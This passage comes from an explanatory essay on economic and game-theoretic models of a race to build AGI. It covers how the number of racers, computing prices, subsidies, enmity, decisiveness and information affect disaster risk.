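Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use "critical market size" for the number of firms above which each firm expects to lose from AGI, rather than gain, but still races to build it. In the simplified version of their model, that number is three. With five firms, each expects a payoff of −0.14 from racing and would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give it 0. But a firm that drops out alone expects −0.29, because it faces the same danger with no chance of winning.

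Dziuda explains the behaviour the same way in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. The article suggests that this is why some AI executives warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that slowed every firm would relieve the pressure to keep pace, so a firm could sincerely want the rule for its own benefit.

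*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, claiming that the shared catastrophe cancels out when either rival compares going ahead with waiting. This is true only if waiting would not make disaster less likely. The claim fails in the Armstrong model because a careful team sometimes wins, and the world is then safer than if a careless team had won.

### More resources, fewer firms

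In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance of disaster if the number of firms is below the critical market size, but raises it if the number is above.

The simplified version behaves the same way once AGI takes time to build and firms care less about the distant future. If resources are so scarce that AGI is far off, the disaster risk is 25 percent for any number of firms. As resources grow, the risk falls towards 20 percent with two firms and rises towards 28.6 percent with five. A win ends the race, so the winner gives up whatever it could have expected from racing on. With two firms, the expected outcome of racing on is good and more resources bring it closer, so a firm is more willing to wait for a safer win. With five, that outcome is bad, and bringing it closer gives each firm more reason to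 hurry.

A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two firms more dangerous. Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors, then supporting the remaining ones so that they have the resources for both safety and capability.

A firm can also reduce the risk of disaster by convincingly promising to go more slowly, since its competitors should then slow down too. In the simplified version with two firms, suppose one commits to spending 10 percent on speed instead of 20. The other's best response is to cut its own share to 15.5 percent, and the disaster risk falls from 20 to about 13 percent. The payoff of the firm that made the promise rises from 0.20 to 0.22, while its rival's rises from 0.20 to 0.38, so each firm would rather the other made the promise.

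Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help, partly by encouraging private firms to take more care. But the project also adds another racer. In the simplified version, when a public project that spends 10 percent on speed joins two firms, the firms raise their own shares spent on speed from 20 to 22 percent, and the overall risk barely changes (19.8 percent).

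### When extra racers make a race safer

A year before he co-wrote the budget model, Polborn reached the opposite result about the number of racers. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), two rivals can be the worst case, and adding more makes everyone less reckless.

The difference lies in the cause of the disaster, which Polborn assumes is crossing a single danger threshold that nobody knows in advance. If any player crosses it, everyone suffers, regardless of who would have won. His example is the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If bombs above some yield would do so, one would be enough.

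Each player chooses how reckless to be, and its chance of winning rises with its recklessness relative to the others'. In equilibrium all the players are equally reckless, even if some fear disaster much more than others, because a player more careful than its most reckless rival loses some chance of winning without making anyone safer. The player that most wants to win alone determines how reckless they all are. In the previous section's example, the doubtful state would likewise make its worried rival as reckless as itself.

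Suppose that one player becomes slightly more reckless than the rest. In the Armstrong model this could harm the player only if it won, but in Polborn's it could do so no matter who wins, because the player's own experiment might cross the threshold. As more players join, the expected harm from recklessness therefore falls much less in Polborn's model than in Armstrong's, while the benefit shrinks because a small edge is less likely to decide a contest with ten players than one with two.

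Polborn writes π for the value of winning divided by the cost of disaster, and α for how strongly recklessness affects who wins, much like decisiveness m. A player with π = 0 would accept no added risk of disaster in order to win. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, at first took that view of the atmosphere, though he later agreed to go ahead if the odds of igniting it were no worse than about three in a million. Rearranging Polborn's equilibrium condition gives the pull towards recklessness as

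απ(n − 1) / [n(n + π)].

The incentive to take risks is stronger with two players than with three only if π is below 1, meaning that the harm from disaster exceeds the benefit of winning. When the prize is large relative to the harm, adding players to a two-player race at first makes it more dangerous, as in the other models.

The table shows how disaster risk changes as the number of racers grows. The Polborn columns assume that α = 1, that the danger threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the players settle on the safest equilibrium. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too. Risk levels can't be compared across columns because the formulas and stakes differ.

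| Racers | Armstrong, µ = 1, e = 1 | Simplified budget model | Polborn, π = 0.5 | Polborn, π = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 8.7% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 28.6% | 6.8% | 34.8% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 31.0% | 4.1% | 31.0% |

Each racer might also have accidents independently of the others. If each has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 19 percent with two racers and 41 percent with five, even if competition doesn't change how they behave.

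A modeller should therefore decide what causes the danger before judging mergers. If it depends on how carefully the winner built its system, fewer racers are better, although Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. If it comes from a threshold in the technology and disaster is much worse than losing, a merger that leaves two racers may be the wrong policy. This matters for proposals to combine the American labs, because China would still be racing. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* expects a merger to reduce racing among Western projects but considers the effect on the race with China unclear. Pooling computing power might speed up the American effort, and China might speed up in response.

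Competition can also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to launch an AI system now or test it first and launch later. The first to launch gets a larger market share, which can push both to launch too early. But a launch also reveals whether the technology is safe, and since AI companies use similar methods, each firm learns something about its own system from its rival's launch. A firm may therefore wait and let its rival take the risk. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from launching too early, to launching too little, to not launching at all.

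This depends on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. The model therefore suits faults that show up in use and can be fixed, but not a disaster that nobody could undo, because waiting for a rival to discover the danger would offer no protection.

### Computing prices and subsidies

In the budget model, firms start with their resources. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make them buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A racer that spends Xₚ on performance reaches performance p = B × Xₚ^β. If it spends Xₛ on safety, its odds of avoiding disaster are

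A × Xₛ^α / p^θ.

The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ shows how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. (This α has nothing to do with Polborn's.)

If a racer doubles its spending on both speed and safety, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, the odds improve by 19 percent if θ = 0.5 and worsen by 16 percent if θ = 1.5. This is why Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical racers, a higher price for computing makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If θ is lower, a tax on chips makes the race more dangerous, because the harm from less spending on safety outweighs the benefit of less spending on speed. They reached this and their other results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not by proof.

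Jensen and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore both find that restrictions on resources can backfire. In the budget model, whether they do depends on how many firms are racing, and in the model with computing prices, it depends on how the technology scales. Someone who argues for scarcer chips on safety grounds has to address both. The argument about technology is hard to make because Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety improves with computing than on how performance does.

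A very large subsidy to one racer makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other racers can no longer compete and the favored racer can spend freely on safety. But a modest subsidy may do harm, because rivals cut back on safety to keep up. When more capable systems are much harder to make safe, subsidizing the more productive racer is usually better than helping the weaker one catch up, though in one example no subsidy was safest at the highest values of θ.

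Subsidising the racer that cares most about safety can be a mistake. If one racer fears disaster more than the other, helping it may push the less careful rival to cut corners by more than the careful one can make up for. Helping the less careful racer relieves the pressure on it, and the careful one is reluctant to cut corners anyway. The answer changes if caring about safety means believing that safety is expensive. When only the winner can cause a disaster and the two racers' beliefs are far enough apart, it is always better to help the one that thinks safety is expensive.

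These subsidies pay for computing power, which the recipient can use for performance or safety. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that the prize is fixed. If a better system were worth more even without rivals, a favored racer might keep using computing power to improve performance.

### Does safety really cost speed?

All these models assume that developers give up some speed for safety. The main objection is that some safety work improves the product, since few people would buy a self-driving car that crashes. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or even negative θ, which means that a system becomes no harder, or even easier, to make safe as its performance improves.

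*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, so for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in safety. How much they invest depends on who their customers are. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, expects government and business customers to be more averse to risk than consumers, who often cannot judge what they are buying. When a company uses its most capable systems internally, no outside customer demands safety, and governments have trouble observing how the systems are used.

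Customers mostly pay to avoid faults they would notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. In the race models, s is the chance of avoiding a disaster that harms everyone, so it mainly measures the kind of safety that customers do not pay for. A modeller who wants to include both kinds of safety should use two variables. Otherwise, readers could mistake evidence that chatbots have become more reliable for evidence that firms are willing to slow down to prevent a catastrophe.

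There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on what developers give up for safety. Rushed tests suggest that companies are reluctant to spend time on testing, though a company might also rush tests because it doubts they are useful. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a forum post, says that cautious labs lose revenue and investment when they refuse profitable contracts on safety grounds, and gives Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense as an example. Anthropic also lost time by delaying the training of its next flagship model. This evidence supports the assumption that some safety work slows developers or costs them money. It doesn't show how much speed or money they must give up for a given reduction in disaster risk, which is what µ, α and θ are supposed to describe, so it gives no basis for choosing their values.

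A developer may also give up more usefulness for safety as its capabilities improve. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, this happens with a reasonable developer in a hurry if each further gain in usefulness matters less to it than the last. Models with a fixed exchange rate between speed and safety leave out this effect.

### When racing cancels a safety breakthrough

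Even if research makes safety easier to achieve, racers may respond by going faster, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, compares this to drivers taking more risks because they wear seatbelts. Drivers usually lose only part of the safety benefit, but companies in a race can lose all of it, because each uses the research to try to build a more powerful and riskier system than its rivals.

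This can happen in the Armstrong model. Five teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 choose s = 0.2. Suppose a discovery raises every system's chance of working by 0.1 without slowing any team. Each team's gains and losses still balance at a total safety of 0.2, so the teams cut their own precautions from 0.2 to 0.1. They all speed up equally, and the chance of disaster remains 80 percent.

With a discovery worth 0.5, by contrast, total safety would rise to 0.5, because the teams would drop all their own precautions but could not go below zero. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern. Safety improvements may not reduce risk until they are large enough for companies to reach a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive, but every further improvement after that does.

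The result also depends on the kind of discovery. Suppose researchers halve the speed that a team loses for each unit of safety, so that the score becomes x − s/2. A small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by only half as much, and equilibrium safety doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4 with five teams and from 0.5 to 1 with two. By contrast, racing cancels a discovery that adds to every team's safety without slowing it, because cutting corners still improves a team's chance of winning as much as before.

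Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies already take as much risk for speed as they can. The improvements only help if companies adopt them, and *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* doubts that they will, since the financial pressure that makes a company reckless may also lead it to reject convincing safety research.

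## Setting the first-mover advantage: the size of the prize and how surely a lead wins it

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real races depend partly on luck, and the winner may get less than it hoped for. A modeller therefore has to set both enmity e, how much a team loses by coming second to a successful rival, and decisiveness m, how reliably a small lead wins. People arguing about whether coming first matters often treat the two as one, although evidence about one may be of little use in estimating the other.

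### What losing costs

Enmity (e) depends on the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs, not on the total benefits of AI. If AGI made both sides ten times richer and left neither at the other's mercy, e would be close to zero.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give existing rivalry and the technology itself as reasons why enmity might be high. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks to beat Britain to an atomic bomb than it took to beat Germany. But even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on a next-generation fighter jet, because coming second does them little harm. The jet example suggests that rivalry leads to high enmity only if the technology also gives the winner something it can use against the loser.

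Enmity also depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose the prize is a steady stream of benefits, which only the winner receives until the loser catches up after L years. From then on both receive it in full. If the racers discount the future at a rate r, the loser gets exp(−rL) of what the winner gets, so

e = 1 − exp(−rL).

| Length of lead | e at r = 5% a year | e at r = 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
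| 7 months | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 4 years | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Permanent | 1 | 1 |

A short lead is worth little on this calculation, even to an impatient racer, but the calculation assumes that the loser catches up. If the winner could use seven months to disarm its rival, or to lock in every customer, L would be infinite and e would be 1. People who disagree about e mostly disagree about whether a winner could make a temporary lead permanent.

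### How surely a lead wins

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a logistic contest function to turn performance into a chance of winning. If i's performance is k₁ and its rival's is k₂, the odds that i wins are exp[m × (k₁ − k₂)] to 1.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 57% |
| 4 | 60% | 77% |
| 10 | 73% | 95% |
| 50 | 99% | almost 100% |

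Only the difference in performance matters, so a racer at 0.9 has the same odds against a rival at 0.8 as a racer at 0.2 has against a rival at 0.1.

The value of m can be interpreted only once the units of performance are known. Here one unit is the speed a racer gains by dropping from full safety to none. One way to choose m is therefore to estimate how often a team that takes no precautions would beat an equally able team that takes every precaution. An estimate of 88 percent gives m = 2, and 98 percent gives m = 4. At m = 10, a value common in worked examples, the careful team would win about once in 22,000 races. A modeler who finds that absurd but thinks m = 10 is right for small differences should make each further cut in safety add less speed, instead of the same amount.

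Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, m, to be low when researchers are still searching a wide space of ideas, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how far extra effort would bring a bomb closer. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the work would take, and it spent heavily on speed. This fits the idea that decisiveness rose as the science became clearer. But the war had also widened by then, which raised enmity, so the example doesn't show how much of the spending was due to each.

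### Why the two parts multiply

Suppose two racers are equally capable, both know it, and both have safety level s. One then cuts its safety level by a small amount ε.

- Its performance moves ahead by ε. When the racers are level, the slope of the contest function is m/4, so its chance of winning rises by mε/4.
- As in the Armstrong model, each extra win is worth es. The gain from the cut is mε/4 × es.
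- The extra risk of disaster in races that it would have won anyway costs it ε/2.

The gain and the cost balance when mes/4 = 1/2, which gives

s = 2/(e × m),

or s = 1 if 2/(e × m) is above 1.

| m | e | e × m | Safety s | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1 | 0% |

Only the product of e and m matters. Halving what a racer gives up by losing makes the race exactly as much safer as halving how surely a lead wins. When the product is below 2, both racers take full precautions. The last row uses the four-year lead from the earlier table, at a discount rate of 5 percent. Racers who expected a lead of that length would take full precautions even in a fairly decisive race.

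When two teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the Armstrong model gives s = µ/(2e). This matches the previous formula when µ = 4/m, so luck in the contest restrains the teams in the same way as not knowing who is ahead.

Racers have little reason to cut corners if doing so barely changes their odds of winning, even if losing means ruin. They also have little reason to do so if second place is nearly as good as first, even if the faster side is sure to win. Anyone who calls AI a winner-take-all race therefore has to defend high values for both the size of the prize and how surely a lead wins it.

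The safety level that equal racers choose reveals only the product e × m, not the two values separately. If they settle on s = 0.5, e × m must be 4, but that could mean e = 1 and m = 4 or e = 0.5 and m = 8. A modeller who guesses the wrong pair will still predict the safety of equal racers correctly, but can go wrong when the racers are unequal. In that case m alone determines how often the better performer wins, and a high enough m also makes it more dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities.

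### The case for a large advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A project with such an advantage could stop anyone else from catching up, so e would be close to 1 even if rivals were only a short time behind when the project gained it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this to the United States and China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a lead of only months could prove permanent if it came at the right time. Once AI can do AI research, the leader can run huge numbers of copies of its best system to build a better one, making years of progress in months. A rival that started a few months behind then faces weapons and cyber tools that would otherwise have arrived in a later decade,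 and the leader can act before the rival catches up.

The argument depends on a very large increase in the speed of technological progress, and many researchers take that possibility seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

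Faster invention still has to become something the winner can use, and this is where the sceptics concentrate their objections.

### The case for a small advantage

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that inventing a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has mattered less to the rise of great powers than spreading it through an economy. This spread takes decades and depends more on engineers, schools and firms than on who made the first breakthrough. If AI follows that pattern, the first country to build AGI gets a head start on a long process that other countries can join.

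AI has so far spread slowly through the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

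James Fearon makes a related argument about military power in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Even if AGI produced a brilliant design for drone swarms, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. Fearon suspects the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry more efficient, which depends more on politics and organisation than on getting AGI first.

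He also thinks nuclear weapons limit how much a country can lose by falling behind. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that protection from a nuclear rival, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs across the border or launch them from under the sea.

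This is a strong argument against e = 1 between nuclear powers, at least if losing means conquest. But Fearon concedes that an AI that could find every flaw in a rival's military networks might greatly help a conventional attack for a while, though he does not know whether that is realistic. The countermeasures he lists also take time to build, and the laggard might not have that time if the leader's technology advanced by decades in a year.

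The precedent sceptics most often cite is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In that time the United States neither stopped the Soviet programme nor forced the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. A lead therefore doesn't guarantee dominance, partly because its holder may not be willing to do what dominance would take. But the precedent is an imperfect guide to superintelligence. The United States had few bombs for most of the monopoly, and each needed scarce material, whereas a developer could copy a superintelligent system onto as many chips as it had.

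### How long leads last now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and this summer, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

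These figures describe models rather than companies, and a company that replaces its own top model keeps its lead. They are also weak evidence of decisiveness, because frequent changes at the top could mean either that luck matters a great deal (a low m) or that several companies are so evenly matched that small differences decide each round (possibly a high m). To tell these apart, you would need to know how often the company with more computing power and better researchers came out ahead.

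The lag between leaders and imitators is better evidence about enmity, because it shows how soon the losers get what the winners have.

| Who trails the frontier | Lag | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, on the overall index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |
| Open-weight models, on the overall index | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight models, on cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

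The first row comes from Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, and the others come from data in its *Open-weight models*. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so once one catches up, the capability is available to every racer with enough chips. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

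The lag is longer in cyber capabilities than overall, which matters because states would care more about cyber weapons than about average test scores. The figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap is growing.

A lag in months is also different from a gap in ability. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lag corresponds to about 8 points. Yet it puts the gap for open-weight models at 8 points too, although they trail by only four months. The two measures can diverge because the frontier moves in jumps. A new model widens the gap in points the day it appears, while the lag in months grows gradually until a rival matches it.

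Losers currently catch up within a year, so by the earlier formula e would be well below 0.2 for anything whose value accrues steadily. This is good evidence against a large first-mover advantage in today's AI.

### Whether AI research can feed itself

The case for a large first-mover advantage concerns a later stage, when AI does the research. Better AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask how close that stage is. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without adding researchers or chips.

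They estimate that a developer gains one point on Epoch's index when its algorithms become about 15 percent more efficient, and that 15 percent more research effort eventually produces an efficiency gain of that size. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

The estimate uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's best models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when Claude's productivity benefit was roughly zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Each point of progress therefore generates a little under 0.6 of another point, so the acceleration would die out by itself.

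Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in another survey of technical workers, would give only about 4 percent per point. On the other hand, the 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and one estimate they cite is tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort grew no faster than they assume, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent figure.

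They believe that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the loop again. Progress might also speed up only in easily checked tasks, such as improving code, without a matching gain in economically or militarily important abilities.

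### What a short lead could become

What happens to a lead depends on whether the loop sustains itself. Suppose the quality of a developer's algorithms, A, improves at the rate A^φ. A 1 percent improvement then raises the rate of discovery by φ percent, and the loop sustains itself when φ is above 1. Suppose also that the leader starts with A at 1.25 and the laggard at 1, that they have the same chips and staff, and that neither copies the other. The table shows the leader's A when the laggard's reaches 4.

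| φ | Laggard | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 400% |

In every row, the laggard follows the leader's path and stays the same length of time behind. With a lag of a few months, the lead can therefore shrink to nothing or become overwhelming.

The same is true of Epoch's index. If progress became three times as fast and China still trailed by seven months, the gap would be about 25 points, close to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill could lead to large differences in power.

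The lag could also change. Imitators learn from the models that leaders release, so the lag could lengthen if a leader with an automated laboratory kept its best system to itself, which might earn it more than a release. A spy who stole the system could instead quickly erase the lead. So the current evidence supports a low e for a race to release the next model. For a race to automate research, a modeller should run both a low and a high value and report whether the conclusion holds for both.

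### When racers believe in a prize that isn't there

Racers act on what they believe e and m to be. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A government that believes the first-mover advantage is large has a reason to race, though neither statement is evidence that it is. The same belief could give a government that is behind a reason to attack the leader before the leader finishes.

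Suppose e is 0.2 and m is 10. Two equal racers who know this choose full safety. If both wrongly believe that e is 1, they choose s = 0.2. The risk of disaster then rises from zero to 80 percent, and each racer's actual expected payoff falls from 0.90 to 0.18.

One mistaken racer does almost as much damage. When beliefs differ, each racer's safety satisfies

m × P(rival wins) × [own safety − (1 − e) × rival's safety] = 1,

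where e is the value that the racer itself believes. If each knows what the other believes, the mistaken racer chooses 0.32 and wins 69 percent of the time. The racer with the correct belief cuts its own safety from 1 to 0.40 to avoid falling too far behind. The risk of disaster is 65 percent, although one of the two knows perfectly well that the prize is small.

Exaggerated claims about a rival can have a similar effect. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would give way, but it built missiles instead. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

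A modeller should therefore use the racers' beliefs to predict what they will do, and the best available estimates to judge what they stand to lose by it. The two are easy to confuse because a company that rushes its safety tests looks the same whether the prize is real or imagined.

Underestimating the prize has the opposite effect. Suppose e is really 1, with m still at 10, but both racers believe e is 0.2. They take full precautions and each can expect 0.5, compared with 0.1 if both knew the truth. But if one racer discovers the true value, it gains by taking fewer precautions, and its rival has to do the same.

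## Setting what the racers know about each other

Racers decide how careful to be based partly on what they know about who is ahead. In the Armstrong model, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en), as derived earlier. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and for public information, where every team knows all teams' capabilities.

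### When each team knows only its own capability

A strong team will probably win anyway, so it gains little from reducing safety and bears most of the danger it adds. A weak team gains more and bears less of the danger. Suppose there are two teams and safety rises in proportion to capability, s = cx. The more capable team always has the higher score, so a team with capability x wins with probability x/µ. Now suppose that team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε.

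- A rival one unit more capable scores only 1 − c higher, because it spends the rest of its advantage on safety. The cut therefore takes the team past any rival that is up to ε/(1 − c) more capable, and the chance of facing such a rival is ε/[(1 − c)µ]. Each extra win is worth es, as before.
- The team would have won anyway with probability x/µ, so the extra danger costs it ε × x/µ.

The gain and the cost balance when es/(1 − c) = x, which gives c = 1/(1 + e). For n teams, the same argument gives

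s = x/(en − e + 1),

or s = 1 if x is above en − e + 1. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 1.4 chooses 0.7 and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

The race becomes more dangerous when each team learns its own capability, because of the 1 − c in the derivation. With µ = 1.5 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75 under no information, and their scores can differ by as much as 1.5. Under private information, each team chooses x/2 and scores x/2, so the scores can differ by at most 0.75. Because the scores are spread over half the range, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by twice as much. The winner's average safety falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

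This is also the condition in which adding teams can make a race safer. Only weak teams skimp heavily on safety, so a dangerous team wins only if all the others are weak too, and that becomes less likely as teams join. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the disaster risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. When µ is 1, the usual pressure of competition outweighs this effect, and the risk rises from 56 to 72 percent. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who split up a project to make the race safer would have to stop the new teams from remembering each other's capabilities.

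### When every team knows all the capabilities

Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and has safety s. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s. Or it can overtake, for which it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning is then worth almost s − Δ. The two options are equally good when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, or s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking it. That level is the leader's lead divided by enmity (e), or full safety if the lead is at least e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6. The second team gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind and at most 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by overtaking. When the lead is zero, each team can gain by choosing slightly less safety than the other, so both end up with no safety.

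Under public information, the disaster risk depends on the gap between the teams' capabilities, not on how high those capabilities are. At e = 1, teams with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.3 face a 30 percent risk if each knows only its own capability, and a 90 percent risk if each also knows the other's. For teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, public information lowers the risk from 55 to 20 percent.

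### Is more information always worse?

People often cite Armstrong and colleagues for the claim that the more the teams know, the greater the danger. The abstract of their report makes that claim, but their own formulas do not support it in general. For two teams, the disaster risk under private information is

- 1 − 2µ/[3(1 + e)] if µ is below 1 + e, and
- (1 + e)²/(3µ²) if µ is higher.

Under public information it is

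- 1 − µ/(3e) if µ is below e, and
- e(3µ − e)/(3µ²) if µ is higher.

| Enmity e | Capability spread µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

No information is the safest condition in every row. But at e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 14 points lower with public information than with private information. Armstrong and colleagues say in the body of their report that public information can be safer than private when µ and e are both low.

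Enmity has this effect because it sets the lead a team needs before it chooses full safety. Lowering e from 1 to 0.5 halves that lead. Under private information, the same change raises a team's safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5.

A large µ favours private information. For a high risk under private information, both teams must be weak, and the chance of that shrinks with the square of µ. Under public information they need only be close together, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to µ. When µ is at least 1 + e, public information is the more dangerous condition if

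µ > [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e),

which is 1.67 at e = 0.5 and 2.47 at e = 0.2. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print a cube where this formula has a square, but the Armstrong formulas give a square.)

In the row with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the risk doubles from 25 to 50 percent when teams learn their own capability, and rises only two more percentage points when they also learn their rival's. The table therefore gives little support to secrecy between rivals at those values. It gives some support to keeping teams ignorant of their own capability, but nobody can make a developer forget how well its systems work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat no information as a lower limit on what real states know.

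### Adding luck

The Armstrong model leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues add it through the contest function described earlier, with decisiveness m.

At m = 10 and e = 1, as calculated earlier, a known tie leads to a safety of 0.20 and a disaster risk of 80 percent. If both racers know that one is ahead by 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.35 and the laggard chooses 0.14. The leader wins 71 percent of the time, so the disaster risk is 1 − (0.71 × 0.35 + 0.29 × 0.14), which is also 71 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps at e = 1.

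| Known gap in capability | Disaster risk with no luck | Disaster risk, m = 10 | Disaster risk, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 71% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 51% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 18% | 15% |

In every column, learning that the racers are far apart makes the race safer, and learning that they are level makes it more dangerous. Luck makes a tie much less dangerous because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. It also makes a clear lead more dangerous because the laggard, which takes few precautions, sometimes wins. At a gap of 1.0 and m = 10, the laggard has a safety level of only 0.11 and wins 11 percent of the time.

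Public information can therefore help or harm, depending on the size of the gap. To find out whether it helps on average, Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the information conditions across all the capabilities the states might have and proved the following.

- Under no information, both states choose s = µ/(2eD), or full safety if that is above 1. D falls from 1 to 0 as luck grows, so luck makes both states more careful.
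- Under private information, a state's safety rises with its capability, as in the Armstrong model.
- In both of these conditions, a more decisive race is always more dangerous, unless the risk is zero. For public information they prove only that risk is higher when m is infinite than when it is close to zero. In their simulations it rises steeply with m and then falls slightly once m passes about 20.
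- No information is always at least as safe as private information.
- Whether public information is safer than private depends on m.

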